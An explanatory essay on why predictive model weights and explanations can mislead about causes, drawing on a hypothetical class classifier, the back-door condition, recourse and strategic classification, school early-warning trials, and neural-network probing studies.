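In April 2014, the sociologists Keith Robinson and Angel Harris published a New York Times op-ed called "Parental Involvement Is Overrated". They reported that "when parents regularly helped with homework, kids usually performed worse." Rafalab considers it very likely that the children got regular help because they were doing badly at school. Tutored students also tend to score lower than untutored ones, but few people would conclude that tutoring makes students perform worse.

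Robinson and Harris found this pattern regardless of social class, ethnic background and the child's grade level. That rules out some confounders, but it is weak evidence against the reversed explanation, that parents help because a child is struggling, since a child can struggle with school in any kind of family. Records of how each child was doing before the help began would be a better test. Even if the reversed explanation is right, it doesn't show that parental help works. Children who receive help could score lower on average whether the help is useful, useless or mildly harmful.

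Banerji and Shotland (2014), in a reply for CNN, called the op-ed's interpretation of the evidence misguided and worried about the message it sent to families and policymakers. *The Broken Compass*, the University of Notre Dame's summary of Robinson and Harris's book, describes the book's claims as more nuanced than the op-ed's. Greene, in *Wrong Diagnosis on Homework Help from Parents*, accused the book itself of mistaking correlation for causation.

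Professor X's students did their homework before the final, so passing cannot have caused the homework. The order of homework and grades is less clear, because both build up over the semester. Perhaps students who get good marks early become more motivated and turn in more homework. If grade affects homework instead of the other way round, the records again stay the same, but the coefficients have different meanings. Homework's coefficient of −1.67 is now its total effect, while grade's coefficient of 3.33 is only its direct effect. Grade's total effect is 3.33 − 0.65 × 1.67 = 2.25, where 0.65 is the average rise in homework for each unit of grade.

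### The back-door condition

When does adjusting for other variables give the effect of an intervention? The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a condition that an analyst can check on a causal diagram. A back-door path is a chain of arrows, pointing in any direction, that connects a feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the feature. These paths can make the feature correlate with the outcome without affecting it. A set of other variables satisfies the back-door condition if

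1. it contains no consequences of the feature, and
2. it blocks every back-door path.

Adjusting for a common cause, or for a link in a chain such as B in A → B → C, blocks a path that runs through it. A collider is a variable that two arrows on the path point to. It already blocks the path, and adjusting for it or one of its consequences opens the path.

If a set of variables C satisfies the condition, the effect of setting the feature to x is

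P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) P(c)

where the sum runs over all values c of those variables. In words, the analyst finds the rate of the outcome at x for each kind of case, then averages these rates using each kind's share of the whole population. Simply looking at the cases that happen to have the value x would weight the rates by the mix of cases found there, which may be quite different.

Zhao and Hastie noticed that a partial dependence plot makes the same calculation, using the model's predictions as the rates. The plot therefore shows the causal effect of a feature whenever the remaining features satisfy the back-door condition and the model predicts well. For homework in Professor X's class, the plot falls from 50% at a score of 0.5 to 38% at 1.5. The plot is the same under all three accounts, so it cannot show the correct causal effect under all of them.

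If preparation decides who passes, the path homework ← preparation → pass is open, and adjusting for grade does not block it. This adjustment also opens another path, homework ← tutor → grade ← preparation → pass, because grade is a collider there. The condition therefore fails, and Professor X would have to measure preparation and adjust for it to meet the condition.

Under separate effects, the only back-door path is homework ← tutor → grade → pass. Adjusting for grade blocks this path because grade is a link in the chain. Homework also does not affect grade in this diagram, so both parts of the condition hold and the plot correctly predicts a fall to 38%.

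If homework raises grades, no arrow points into homework, so there is no back-door path to block. Grade is a consequence of homework, so it fails the first part of the condition. The right choice is therefore to adjust for nothing. Among students whose homework score happens to be 1.5, 73% pass, and 73% would also pass if Professor X set everyone's score to 1.5.

In that last case, the classifier can still help if Professor X knows the diagram. *Causal Dependence Plots* uses a similar example with parental income, school funding and graduates' starting salaries. One curve, the ordinary partial dependence plot, shows how a model's salary predictions change with income when funding stays at its observed value. The other lets funding respond to income before the model predicts salary. Applying the second method to the students means raising the homework score, letting the grade rise with it,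 and giving both new scores to the classifier. The average prediction then rises to 73%, with the same weights that gave 38%.

Partial dependence plots also have a practical weakness. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that changing one feature without changing those correlated with it creates unrealistic cases. The plot for homework includes students with a homework score of 1.5 and a grade of −1, a combination almost nobody in the class has. This is harmless for the invented class because the formula is exact everywhere. A real classifier would have to extrapolate, and the plot would give those less reliable predictions the same weight in the average as the well-founded ones.

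Zhao and Hastie applied the method to the Boston data to see how air pollution affects house prices. They assumed that pollution affects none of the other recorded attributes and that those attributes block every back-door path. Predicted prices barely changed until the concentration of nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 in the data's units, and then dropped. They leave open whether pollution or a remaining confounder causes the drop, and they admit that the assumptions behind their examples are subjective. They think a causal reading requires a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the subject to draw the causal diagram, and a suitable plot. They recommend treating the results as hypotheses to test, not as a replacement for an experiment.

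### A simulated subscription business

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show how these errors combine in a more realistic model. They simulated 10,000 customers who either renew a subscription or let it lapse. They then trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict renewal from eight features, and applied SHAP to its predictions. Because they had written the simulation, they could compare the results with the true effects.

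| Feature | What SHAP showed | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff offer discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Ad spend | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
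| Sales calls | A modest increase | A larger increase | The model credits part of the effect to "interactions", which calls produce |
| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | About the same | The economy is independent of the other causes |

SHAP ranked discount, ad spend and reported bugs as the three most important features, and it was misleading about the effects of all three. A manager might dismiss the idea of adding bugs to keep customers, but could much more easily act on the mistaken conclusion about advertising because it sounds sensible.

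For ad spend, the simulation's data contain everything an analyst needs, because both of its causes are among the eight features. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, a method that adjusts for confounders with any predictive model:

1. Predict ad spend from the possible confounders.
2. Predict renewal from the same variables.
3. Test whether the part of ad spend that the first model failed to predict is related to the part of renewal that the second model failed to predict.

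If advertising worked, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades would suggest should also renew more often than expected. The method found no evidence that they did (p = 0.85).

The same method failed on discounts. In the simulation, a discount slightly raises the chance of renewal, but the method estimated a large negative effect with the other seven features as controls. Customers' need for the product affects both discounts and renewals, and the data didn't include it. Double machine learning can handle complicated relationships between measured variables, but it still relies on the back-door condition. On Professor X's records, with grade as the control, it would estimate that homework lowers the chance of passing, whichever account is true.

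In the simulation, a sales call affects renewal in three ways. The renewal formula gives it a weight of 0.005 directly, 0.015 through the interaction it creates, and 0.018 through the customer's greater need for the product. Controlling for interactions removes the 0.015 from the estimated effect. When the team trained a model on sales calls alone, its estimate came closer to the true total effect.

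Dillon and colleagues suggest that an analyst who is unsure about a feature should generally control for it, because an unnecessary control tends to hide or split up a real effect, while a missing one tends to create an effect that doesn't exist. The invented class is a counterexample. If homework raises grades, controlling for grade changes the estimate from a benefit of 1.80 to a harm of 1.67, and Professor X would be better off with the raw pass rates. Controlling for a collider can also create an effect that doesn't exist. The suggestion may work as a default for features that clearly come before the one of interest, but grade and homework accumulate together, so grade doesn't clearly come first.

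When a confounder is hidden, Dillon and colleagues recommend some form of randomisation. A company that can't randomly assign a treatment may still be able to encourage randomly chosen customers to take it up, for example by emailing them about a new feature. Professor X could send homework reminders to a random half of the class. If the reminders affect exam results only by getting students to do more homework, a difference in pass rates between the halves would show that homework has an effect, even if nobody had measured how prepared the students were.

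### Causes of the prediction and causes of the outcome

Under every account, entering a higher homework score in a student's record lowers the classifier's log-odds by 1.67. Homework is therefore a cause of the prediction even if it has no effect on passing. Chen and Bhatia (2025), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, distinguish causes of the prediction from causes of the outcome, using a model that predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. In their diagram of the patient, changing the prescription has no effect on the symptom, but it can change the prediction because the prescription is one of the model's inputs.

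Causes of the prediction are much easier to find. A prediction cannot affect the inputs that produced it, and no hidden factor can influence the prediction without going through those inputs. Chen and Bhatia show that under these conditions, if every combination of inputs can occur, a feature directly causes the prediction exactly when the two remain dependent after accounting for all the other features. Someone with access to the model can change an input and see whether the prediction changes. Finding causes is harder if the explanation uses broader concepts than the model's inputs, such as an object in a photograph instead of its pixels. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that hidden confounding between feature and prediction is then possible.

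Molnar and colleagues observe that most interpretation methods describe the model, but their users often want to learn about the process that generated the data. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a result about the model also holds for that process. They switch a feature from 0 to 1 in the model's input, keep the other features the same, and average the change in the prediction. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales would respond to this switch, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

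They prove that, under several assumptions, the average change is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data, the features must not include any consequences of the outcome, and there must be no unobserved variables. The data must also be "faithful" to the causal diagram, meaning that no effects cancel out exactly and hide a real connection. Unlike the back-door condition, this result doesn't require a full diagram of how the features affect one another. But it identifies only direct causes. If homework raises grades, the test correctly identifies homework as a direct cause of passing, but the model's negative response to homework is still the wrong guide to whether teachers should assign more.

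When some causes are unobserved, Cheng and colleagues prove a weaker result, which also allows a non-zero change for a proxy (an observed consequence of a hidden cause). They consider a proxy a suitable substitute for the hidden cause when the aim is to explain a model, but it is not one when the aim is to change the outcome. If preparation decides who passes, homework and grade are both proxies for it, and Professor X could raise either one without helping any student pass.

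## What happens when people act on accurate predictions

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision from a model. For example, a refused borrower might learn that the model would have approved the loan if they had $2,000 more in savings. The model's owner can check that following the advice would change the decision, but this doesn't show whether the extra savings would make the borrower more likely to repay.

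### Advice for changing a decision

The simplest recourse is a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input on the other side of the decision boundary. Suppose Professor X's department excuses students from a remedial class if the classifier predicts that they will pass. The average failing student scores zero on both features and has a predicted 7.6% chance of passing. As before, the nearest point on the boundary has a grade 0.6 higher and a homework score 0.3 lower. A student who gets just past that point is excused. If homework and grade separately affect passing, the student's real chance has risen to about 50%. If preparation decides who passes, the chance is still 7.6%, and the student also misses the remedial class.

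The advice may also be impossible to follow, because changing one feature can change another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore look for the cheapest action instead of the nearest point. Their method works out what a person's features would be after an action, including its consequences for other features, and requires the classifier to accept that result. It needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each feature as a function of its causes and a remainder specific to the person. The calculation has three steps:

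1. Use the person's current features to find the remainders.
2. Replace the equations of the features that the person acts on with their new values.
3. Recalculate every other feature.

Suppose that homework raises grades, and that students can choose how much homework to turn in but can't set their own grades. If the average failing student turns in 0.3 less, as the counterfactual explanation suggests, the grade falls too and the predicted chance of passing drops below 5%. To reach the boundary, the student has to turn in about 1.4 more, which raises the grade by about the same amount. The two methods lead to opposite advice about homework for the same student and classifier.

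Karimi and colleagues still aim for acceptance by the classifier. If preparation decides who passes, a failing student could move to a tutor who marks more generously. Once both scores had risen by 1.5, the student would be on the boundary without having learned anything, although the causal model of the features would be correct.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023) rule out this kind of advice in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse*. They look for the easiest action that gives the person at least a chosen probability of a good outcome, such as an 80% chance of actually passing. Changing tutors doesn't meet that threshold. If only preparation before the course matters, no action open to the student meets it, and an honest adviser would tell the student that nothing on the list will help.

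| Method | What it minimises | Condition | Causal knowledge needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual explanation | Distance to the new input | The classifier accepts the new input | None |
| Karimi and colleagues | Cost of the action | The classifier accepts the person after the action | How the features affect one another |
| König and colleagues | Cost of the action | The outcome is good with a chosen probability | How the features affect one another and the outcome |

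People rarely know the full equations. If there are no hidden common causes, an analyst with only a causal diagram can estimate an action's average effect on people with similar features, but not its effect on one particular person. Professor X doesn't even know which diagram is correct, since at least three diagrams fit the records.

### Gaming and improvement

People also change their behaviour without any advice if they know how a decision depends on their features. AIhub's *Strategic instrumental variable regression* (2021) connects this to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If enough students moved to generous tutors, high scores would predict passing less well.

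Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate gaming from improvement. In their model, a person with features x chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the classifier's output and c is the cost of the action. The improvement that a classifier brings about is the average outcome after everyone has responded to it, minus the average outcome before. If this is positive, the classifier incentivises improvement. Otherwise they call the response gaming.

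Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired will also become more skilled. If skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions won't change applicants' skill. The company's past records could look the same in either case. Miller and colleagues also cite evidence that rewarding punctuality does not raise productivity, although it sounds as if it should.

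Could a clever enough procedure find a classifier that rewards real improvement without working out what causes what? Miller and colleagues prove that it could not. Imagine a causal diagram with all its lines drawn but no arrowheads, and a procedure that always finds an improving classifier when one exists and otherwise reports failure. To find the direction of the line between A and B:

1. Treat B as the outcome to improve.
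2. Make every action except changing A too expensive to be worthwhile.
3. Run the procedure. If it returns a classifier, A affects B. If it reports failure, B affects A.

Doing this for each line would determine the direction of every arrow, which observational data generally can't do. Professor X's records, for example, fit both an arrow from homework to grade and one from grade to homework. A procedure that always succeeded would therefore have to solve a causal problem that its data can't settle. The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that people can always improve an effect by changing its cause in some way. Miller and colleagues claim that designers are unlikely to find good incentives without causal reasoning, not that such incentives are impossible.

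Experimenting with the decision rule can provide the missing information. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* gets around the result by trying a sequence of rules and observing how people respond to each. Professor X could vary the credit for homework between randomly chosen sections of the course. Students would do more homework where it earned more credit, and the exam results would show whether the extra work had helped.

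A classifier can encourage people to improve the outcome even if it doesn't use only causes of that outcome. Suppose that studying increases knowledge and knowledge raises the average grade. The grade is then a consequence of knowledge, and a student could also raise it by other means, such as haggling over marks. But if studying makes a higher grade much easier to get, students who want the grade will study. Miller and colleagues work through a similar example, in which a classifier that uses only a consequence of the outcome still leads to improvement because people find it easier to change the cause along with the consequence than to change the consequence alone. Whether people improve therefore depends on which route to a better score is easiest for them, and this can't be determined from the classifier's weights.

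A bank that cares only about predicting repayment has a different reason to prefer causal features. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) proves that a classifier based on causal features has the lowest possible error after people have adapted to it, if the adaptation is large enough and the noise in the outcome stays within certain bounds. The proof concerns accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone's finances improve.

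### Flagging students in Wisconsin

Schools usually keep their predictions to themselves and use them to decide which students get help. By 2015, over half of American public schools had some kind of early warning system for students likely to drop out. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated a system that Wisconsin introduced in 2012. Each year, the system uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance that a student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. Schools see this estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The state recommends that they attend to high-risk students first.

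The researchers followed about 215,000 eighth-graders to the end of high school. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk. A randomly chosen graduate had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time. The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating, but students with higher scores did graduate more often.

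Students labeled high-risk were already more likely to drop out, so comparing their graduation rate with that of other students wouldn't show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Students whose estimated chance of graduating was slightly below about 75.5% usually got the high-risk label, while those slightly above got the moderate label. These students should be almost identical apart from the label, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cutoff would be an effect of the label.

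Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) summarises these results as weak or null effects. That is a little too negative, because the data can't distinguish no benefit from a five-point increase, which would be valuable. Five points is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

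The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff. Students with a 30% chance of graduating might have gained more or less from their label. If a counsellor with limited time helps flagged students at the expense of those just above the cutoff, the gap between the two groups will be larger than the system's overall benefit.

When an early warning system helps schools prevent dropouts, its predictions look less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues say that a high-risk label should be a self-negating prophecy, since the school is supposed to respond by preventing the dropout. Every flagged student who graduates because of the school's help is then counted as a false alarm. A system whose warnings are ignored may therefore score better on accuracy than one that helps keep students in school.

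The ranking also had a problem that measuring accuracy didn't reveal. About 80% of White students with scores around 0.35 graduated, as did about 80% of non-White students with scores around 0.6. The two groups were at equal risk, but a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first.

Perdomo and colleagues doubt that schools need individual scores. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, features such as test scores are only weakly related to graduation. They argue that directing help to students by school and district would have raised graduation at least as much as the individual scores did. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would be much easier to act on. The argument depends on help working equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If some students respond far better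 than their classmates, a school that can identify them would do better to choose individual students. The team also warns against applying the conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

Randomised trials of similar systems have been shorter. In a 2014 trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, the US Department of Education assigned roughly half of the schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, including suspensions and low grade averages, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that these systems can also reduce course failure. Many of the schools had trouble implementing the system, and one year is too short to observe graduation.

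### Coaching in Toronto

Even with a perfect list of struggling students, a school needs something that helps them. Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2020), in *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging*, tested several cheap kinds of help on 19,864 students at the University of Toronto. Students in first-year economics courses had to complete an online exercise for a small part of their grade. The researchers randomly gave some of them a personality test, as a control, and the others one of four kinds of coaching:

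- online advice about studying and planning
- online advice followed by one-way text messages
- online advice followed by text conversations with an experienced older student
- online advice followed by regular meetings with a coach, for a group of only 90 students

None of the four improved average grades in the first semester. For students overall, the researchers could rule out gains larger than 8% of a standard deviation, or about one percentage point. Grades in the control group averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points.

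The study also tested whether students at greater risk gained more from coaching. The researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted which students would average below 60%, mainly from school grades and family background, and then ranked everyone by predicted risk. They found no clear benefit from coaching for the students the model placed at highest risk.

The coaching did change some behaviour. Students with a coach to text reported studying about 1.3 hours more per week, and in the last year of the trials a time diary suggested about two hours more. Students who had coaching online or by text also reported slightly better mental health. Studying was weakly associated with higher grades. Oreopoulos and Petronijevic calculate that 13 more hours a week would raise mathematics grades by at most 5.7 points, so an extra 2.3 hours would add about one point. The trial could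 easily have missed an effect that small.

A feature can have a real effect on the outcome and still be a poor target for Professor X if the available methods barely change it. Students in the control group expected an average of 80.7% and got 69.2%. When they found the work harder than they had thought, many lowered their expectations instead of studying more.

### Referrals in South Carolina

The University of South Carolina had better results with a seemingly similar programme. *Early Intervention in College Classes and Improved Student Outcomes* (Gordanier, Hauk and Sankaran, 2018) examines its use in introductory economics courses in spring 2017. After four weeks, instructors referred every student who had scored below 70% on quizzes and homework to a support centre, which offered tutoring and help with study skills. Attendance was optional. Students who had missed too many classes were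 referred whatever their score, so the main analysis excludes them.

Of the remaining 640 students, 18% fell below the cutoff. Like the Wisconsin study, this one compared students just below the cutoff with those just above it, using their scores on 20 final-exam questions that all sections shared. Referral raised these scores by about 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points, or roughly one and a half questions.

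The main worry is that 70% was also the mark needed for a C, which economics and business majors had to get, so students just below it might have worked harder even without a referral. The researchers found almost no similar jump among students from the previous year, when there were no referrals. They also found no consistent jump among students who had been referred for poor attendance regardless of their score, but this is weak evidence because only 41 of those students were near the cutoff.

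The estimate is imprecise. Based on 228 students near the cutoff, it is 7.6 points with a standard error of 3.4, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 14 points. In a narrower group of 148 students, the effect is similar in size but not statistically significant. An effect of 7.6 points is about 0.6 standard deviations, far larger than any effect consistent with the Toronto study.

The two findings may differ because the South Carolina referral reached students after a month of weak results and offered tutoring in the course itself, while most of the Toronto students received general advice at the start of the semester. The referral also told students how they were doing, which may have been enough to make some of them work harder. Across all the business school classes that made referrals, only 42% of referred students visited the centre. If visits explained the whole effect and the same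 share applied here, each visitor would have gained about 17 points. That seems a lot for a few sessions with a peer tutor, so either the warning itself helped or the true effect is nearer the bottom of the interval.

Students with below-average scores on the mathematics placement test gained 17.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the rest. These figures are even less certain because they come from groups of 97 and 131 students, but they suggest that the weaker students had more to gain in this case.

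Past records alone would probably have made referral look useless or harmful, as they often do with tutoring. A classifier trained on these records without the four-week scores could easily give referral a negative weight, and an administrator who treated that weight as advice would close the support centre.

### Assigning homework at random

Neither coaching nor referral isolates homework, the feature Professor X's classifier weighs negatively. Grodner and Rupp (2013) came closer in *The Role of Homework in Student Learning Outcomes* by randomly assigning introductory microeconomics students to a group that was required to do homework or a group that was not. The required group had test scores about 5 to 6% higher, had fewer failures and was more likely to stay in the course. Students who had started badly benefited most.

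Kontur and Terry inferred the reverse from their physics cadets, among whom weaker students who did more homework scored lower. The course material and students differed, so homework could have helped in one course and hurt in the other. But the economics trial has a large advantage because its students, unlike the cadets, did not choose their group.

The trial measures what happens when an instructor requires homework, which is the decision Professor X can make. Some students in the optional group may have done the problems anyway. If so, the effect of doing them is larger than the difference between the groups. The measured difference is a total effect, so it can be positive even when a classifier's weight on homework is negative.

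### Choosing whom to help and what to change

A classifier can help Professor X choose which students to help without showing what would help them. Some decisions require only a prediction. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy day with someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. The first person only needs to know how likely rain is, because an umbrella keeps its owner dry without affecting the weather, while the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

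They write the payoff of a decision as π(x, y), where x is the action and y is the outcome. The benefit of a little more x is

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y)(∂y/∂x)

An umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so ∂y/∂x is zero and the second term disappears. The first term depends on whether it rains, which makes a good forecast valuable. The value of a rain dance depends entirely on ∂y/∂x, the effect of dancing on rain, which a forecast doesn't provide.

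Kleinberg and colleagues consider hip and knee replacements. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to appear, so patients who will soon die of other causes go through the pain but gain little. Predicting who will die within the year can therefore help doctors choose patients better, even though the prediction doesn't show how to keep anyone alive.

Booking rooms for the resit exam is an umbrella problem for Professor X, who only needs to know how many students will fail. It doesn't matter for this decision that the weight on homework is negative. Tutoring is different because it is meant to change who fails.

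Liu and colleagues distinguish between giving tutoring to the students most likely to fail and giving it to those who would gain most. Let Y(0) be a student's outcome without tutoring and Y(1) the outcome with it. A risk-based rule ranks students by their expected outcome without tutoring, E[Y(0) | X], while an effect-based rule ranks them by the expected difference, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

Suppose tutoring adds exactly 1 to every student's log-odds of passing. Its effect is the same for everyone on that scale, but the number of extra passes it produces varies a great deal with how likely the students were to pass without it.

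| Chance of passing without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | Extra passes per 100 students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 7.6% | 18.2% | 10.7 |
| 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 |

A hundred tutoring places would produce about eight times as many extra passes among students with a 37.8% chance of passing as among those with a 1.8% chance. A different kind of help could reverse the order. If a treatment cut everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, the risk would fall by five percentage points for a patient at 20% and by only one for a patient at 4%, so the riskiest patients would be the right ones to treat. The classifier estimates each person's chance of the outcome without help, but someone has to measure how much the help changes it.

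Professor X might still prefer to help the students at greatest risk, even if fewer students pass as a result. Liu and colleagues accept need as a legitimate reason for a risk-based rule, but they want institutions to make that choice openly. They give the example of American courts, where a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date also guides decisions about supervised release. Depending on the place, supervision can mean support from counsellors or an electronic tag, and there is no reason to expect the people with the highest scores to respond to both in the same way.

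Past data can also distort the predicted risk. In Britain, doctors use a model called QRISK to estimate a patient's chance of cardiovascular disease within ten years, and guidelines suggest considering statins above 10%. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) point out in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* that this decision requires knowing the patient's risk without treatment. Some patients in the data behind such models started treatment later, which lowers the risk the model predicts. A doctor also cannot enter a lower weight or a non-smoker's status into the model and trust the drop in predicted risk as the benefit of losing weight or quitting. Lin and colleagues found only 13 suitable papers on methods that could answer such questions. Some combined a prediction model with treatment effects from clinical trials, but most estimated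 both the model and the effects from observational data, which again requires measuring every confounder.

Better targeting doesn't guarantee better results. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which randomly chosen job-centre caseworkers could see which programme was estimated to help each jobseeker most. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme based on student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the predictions and the advising together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting who needed help.

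## What a probe's accuracy shows about a network

Researchers who study neural networks often face a version of Professor X's problem. They can fit a very accurate classifier to a network's internal activity and then want to know how the network would behave if that activity were different.

A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At every layer it computes an activation for each token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From the last layer's activations it calculates how likely each possible next token is. A researcher who wants to know whether a middle layer holds information about gender would usually train a probe:

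1. Collect sentences and label each one as being about a man or a woman.
2. Run the network on every sentence and record an activation at the chosen layer.
3. Fit a classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts the label from the activation. The network itself does not change.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.

| Professor X's class | A probed network |
| --- | --- |
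| A student's scores | The activation for one input |
| Pass or fail | The property, such as gender |
| The classifier | The probe |
| The exam result Professor X wants to change | The network's output |

In the class example, the label and the outcome are both whether a student passes. A probe's label usually describes the network's input, such as the gender of the person in a sentence, while the researcher cares about the output, such as whether the network continues the sentence with "he" or "she". If a probe predicts gender with 95% accuracy, gender can be decoded from the activations. The network may still choose its pronouns without using that information, just as homework can predict passing when only preparation decides who passes.

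A probe's accuracy on a set of activations may not match how much those activations affect the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, on a counting task. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well from the patches showing the objects, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

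*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe scored 100% at all 32 layers. Its accuracy therefore did not distinguish layer 5, where interventions had by far their clearest effect.

### Setting an activation and running the network again

A researcher can run a network twice on the same sentence and overwrite an activation the second time. This is a literal do(x). Everything before the edit is identical in both runs, so no hidden common cause can explain a difference in the output. Professor X cannot have a student take the same exam twice with only the homework score changed, and so has to choose between causal diagrams that all fit the records.

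The edit has to cover every route by which the information could reach the output. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. If a researcher erases gender from the last token's activation, attention in a later layer may copy it back from a name ten words earlier. An unchanged output would then show only that the output didn't depend on that one copy. For a single next-token prediction, the activations of all tokens at one layer determine the output, so editing all of them closes these routes. But the information may remain in another direction of the edited activations.

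Changing an activation along a probe's direction and rerunning the network gives an unconfounded estimate of the edit's effect, but how to interpret the edit depends on how the researcher found the direction. If the sentences about women mention nursing more often than the sentences about men, a probe for gender may partly detect nursing. The edit would then change what the activation encodes about both gender and nursing.

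The experiment also tests only the network. If a network predicts exam results from student records, editing its representation of homework can show whether the prediction depends on homework, but not whether homework helps students pass.

### When the probe learns the task itself

Another worry about probes is that the classifier, rather than the network, computes the property. If an activation preserves the whole input, a large enough classifier with enough data can learn to predict almost any property of the input, even one the network didn't compute.

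In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising labels. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and labels for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. The network could not have learned these labels, so a probe had to memorise them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

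| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the 1,000-unit network adds 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so the extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

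Later work questioned the use of random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, which makes the task trivial for a probe that only memorises and quite unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. This is probably because each word keeps the same random label, so if the activations make words easy to identify, even a weak probe can look up their labels.

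*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that has to memorise its answers needs a longer message, even if it is just as accurate.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) use a causal diagram to separate what the network learned from what the probe learned in its own training. They studied a small language model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training data gave the robot's first and last positions, and the probe had to predict the positions in between. Jin and Rinard then trained a second probe on the same activations, with labels generated by giving the commands different meanings. The probe for the true meanings was more accurate. If the alternative meanings are at least as easy for a probe to learn, that advantage must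 come from what the network learned. The method is hard to apply to ordinary language because it needs an alternative meaning for comparison, and nobody can specify what English would look like if, for example, "dog" were an adverb.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which of a model's intermediate states will let it recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

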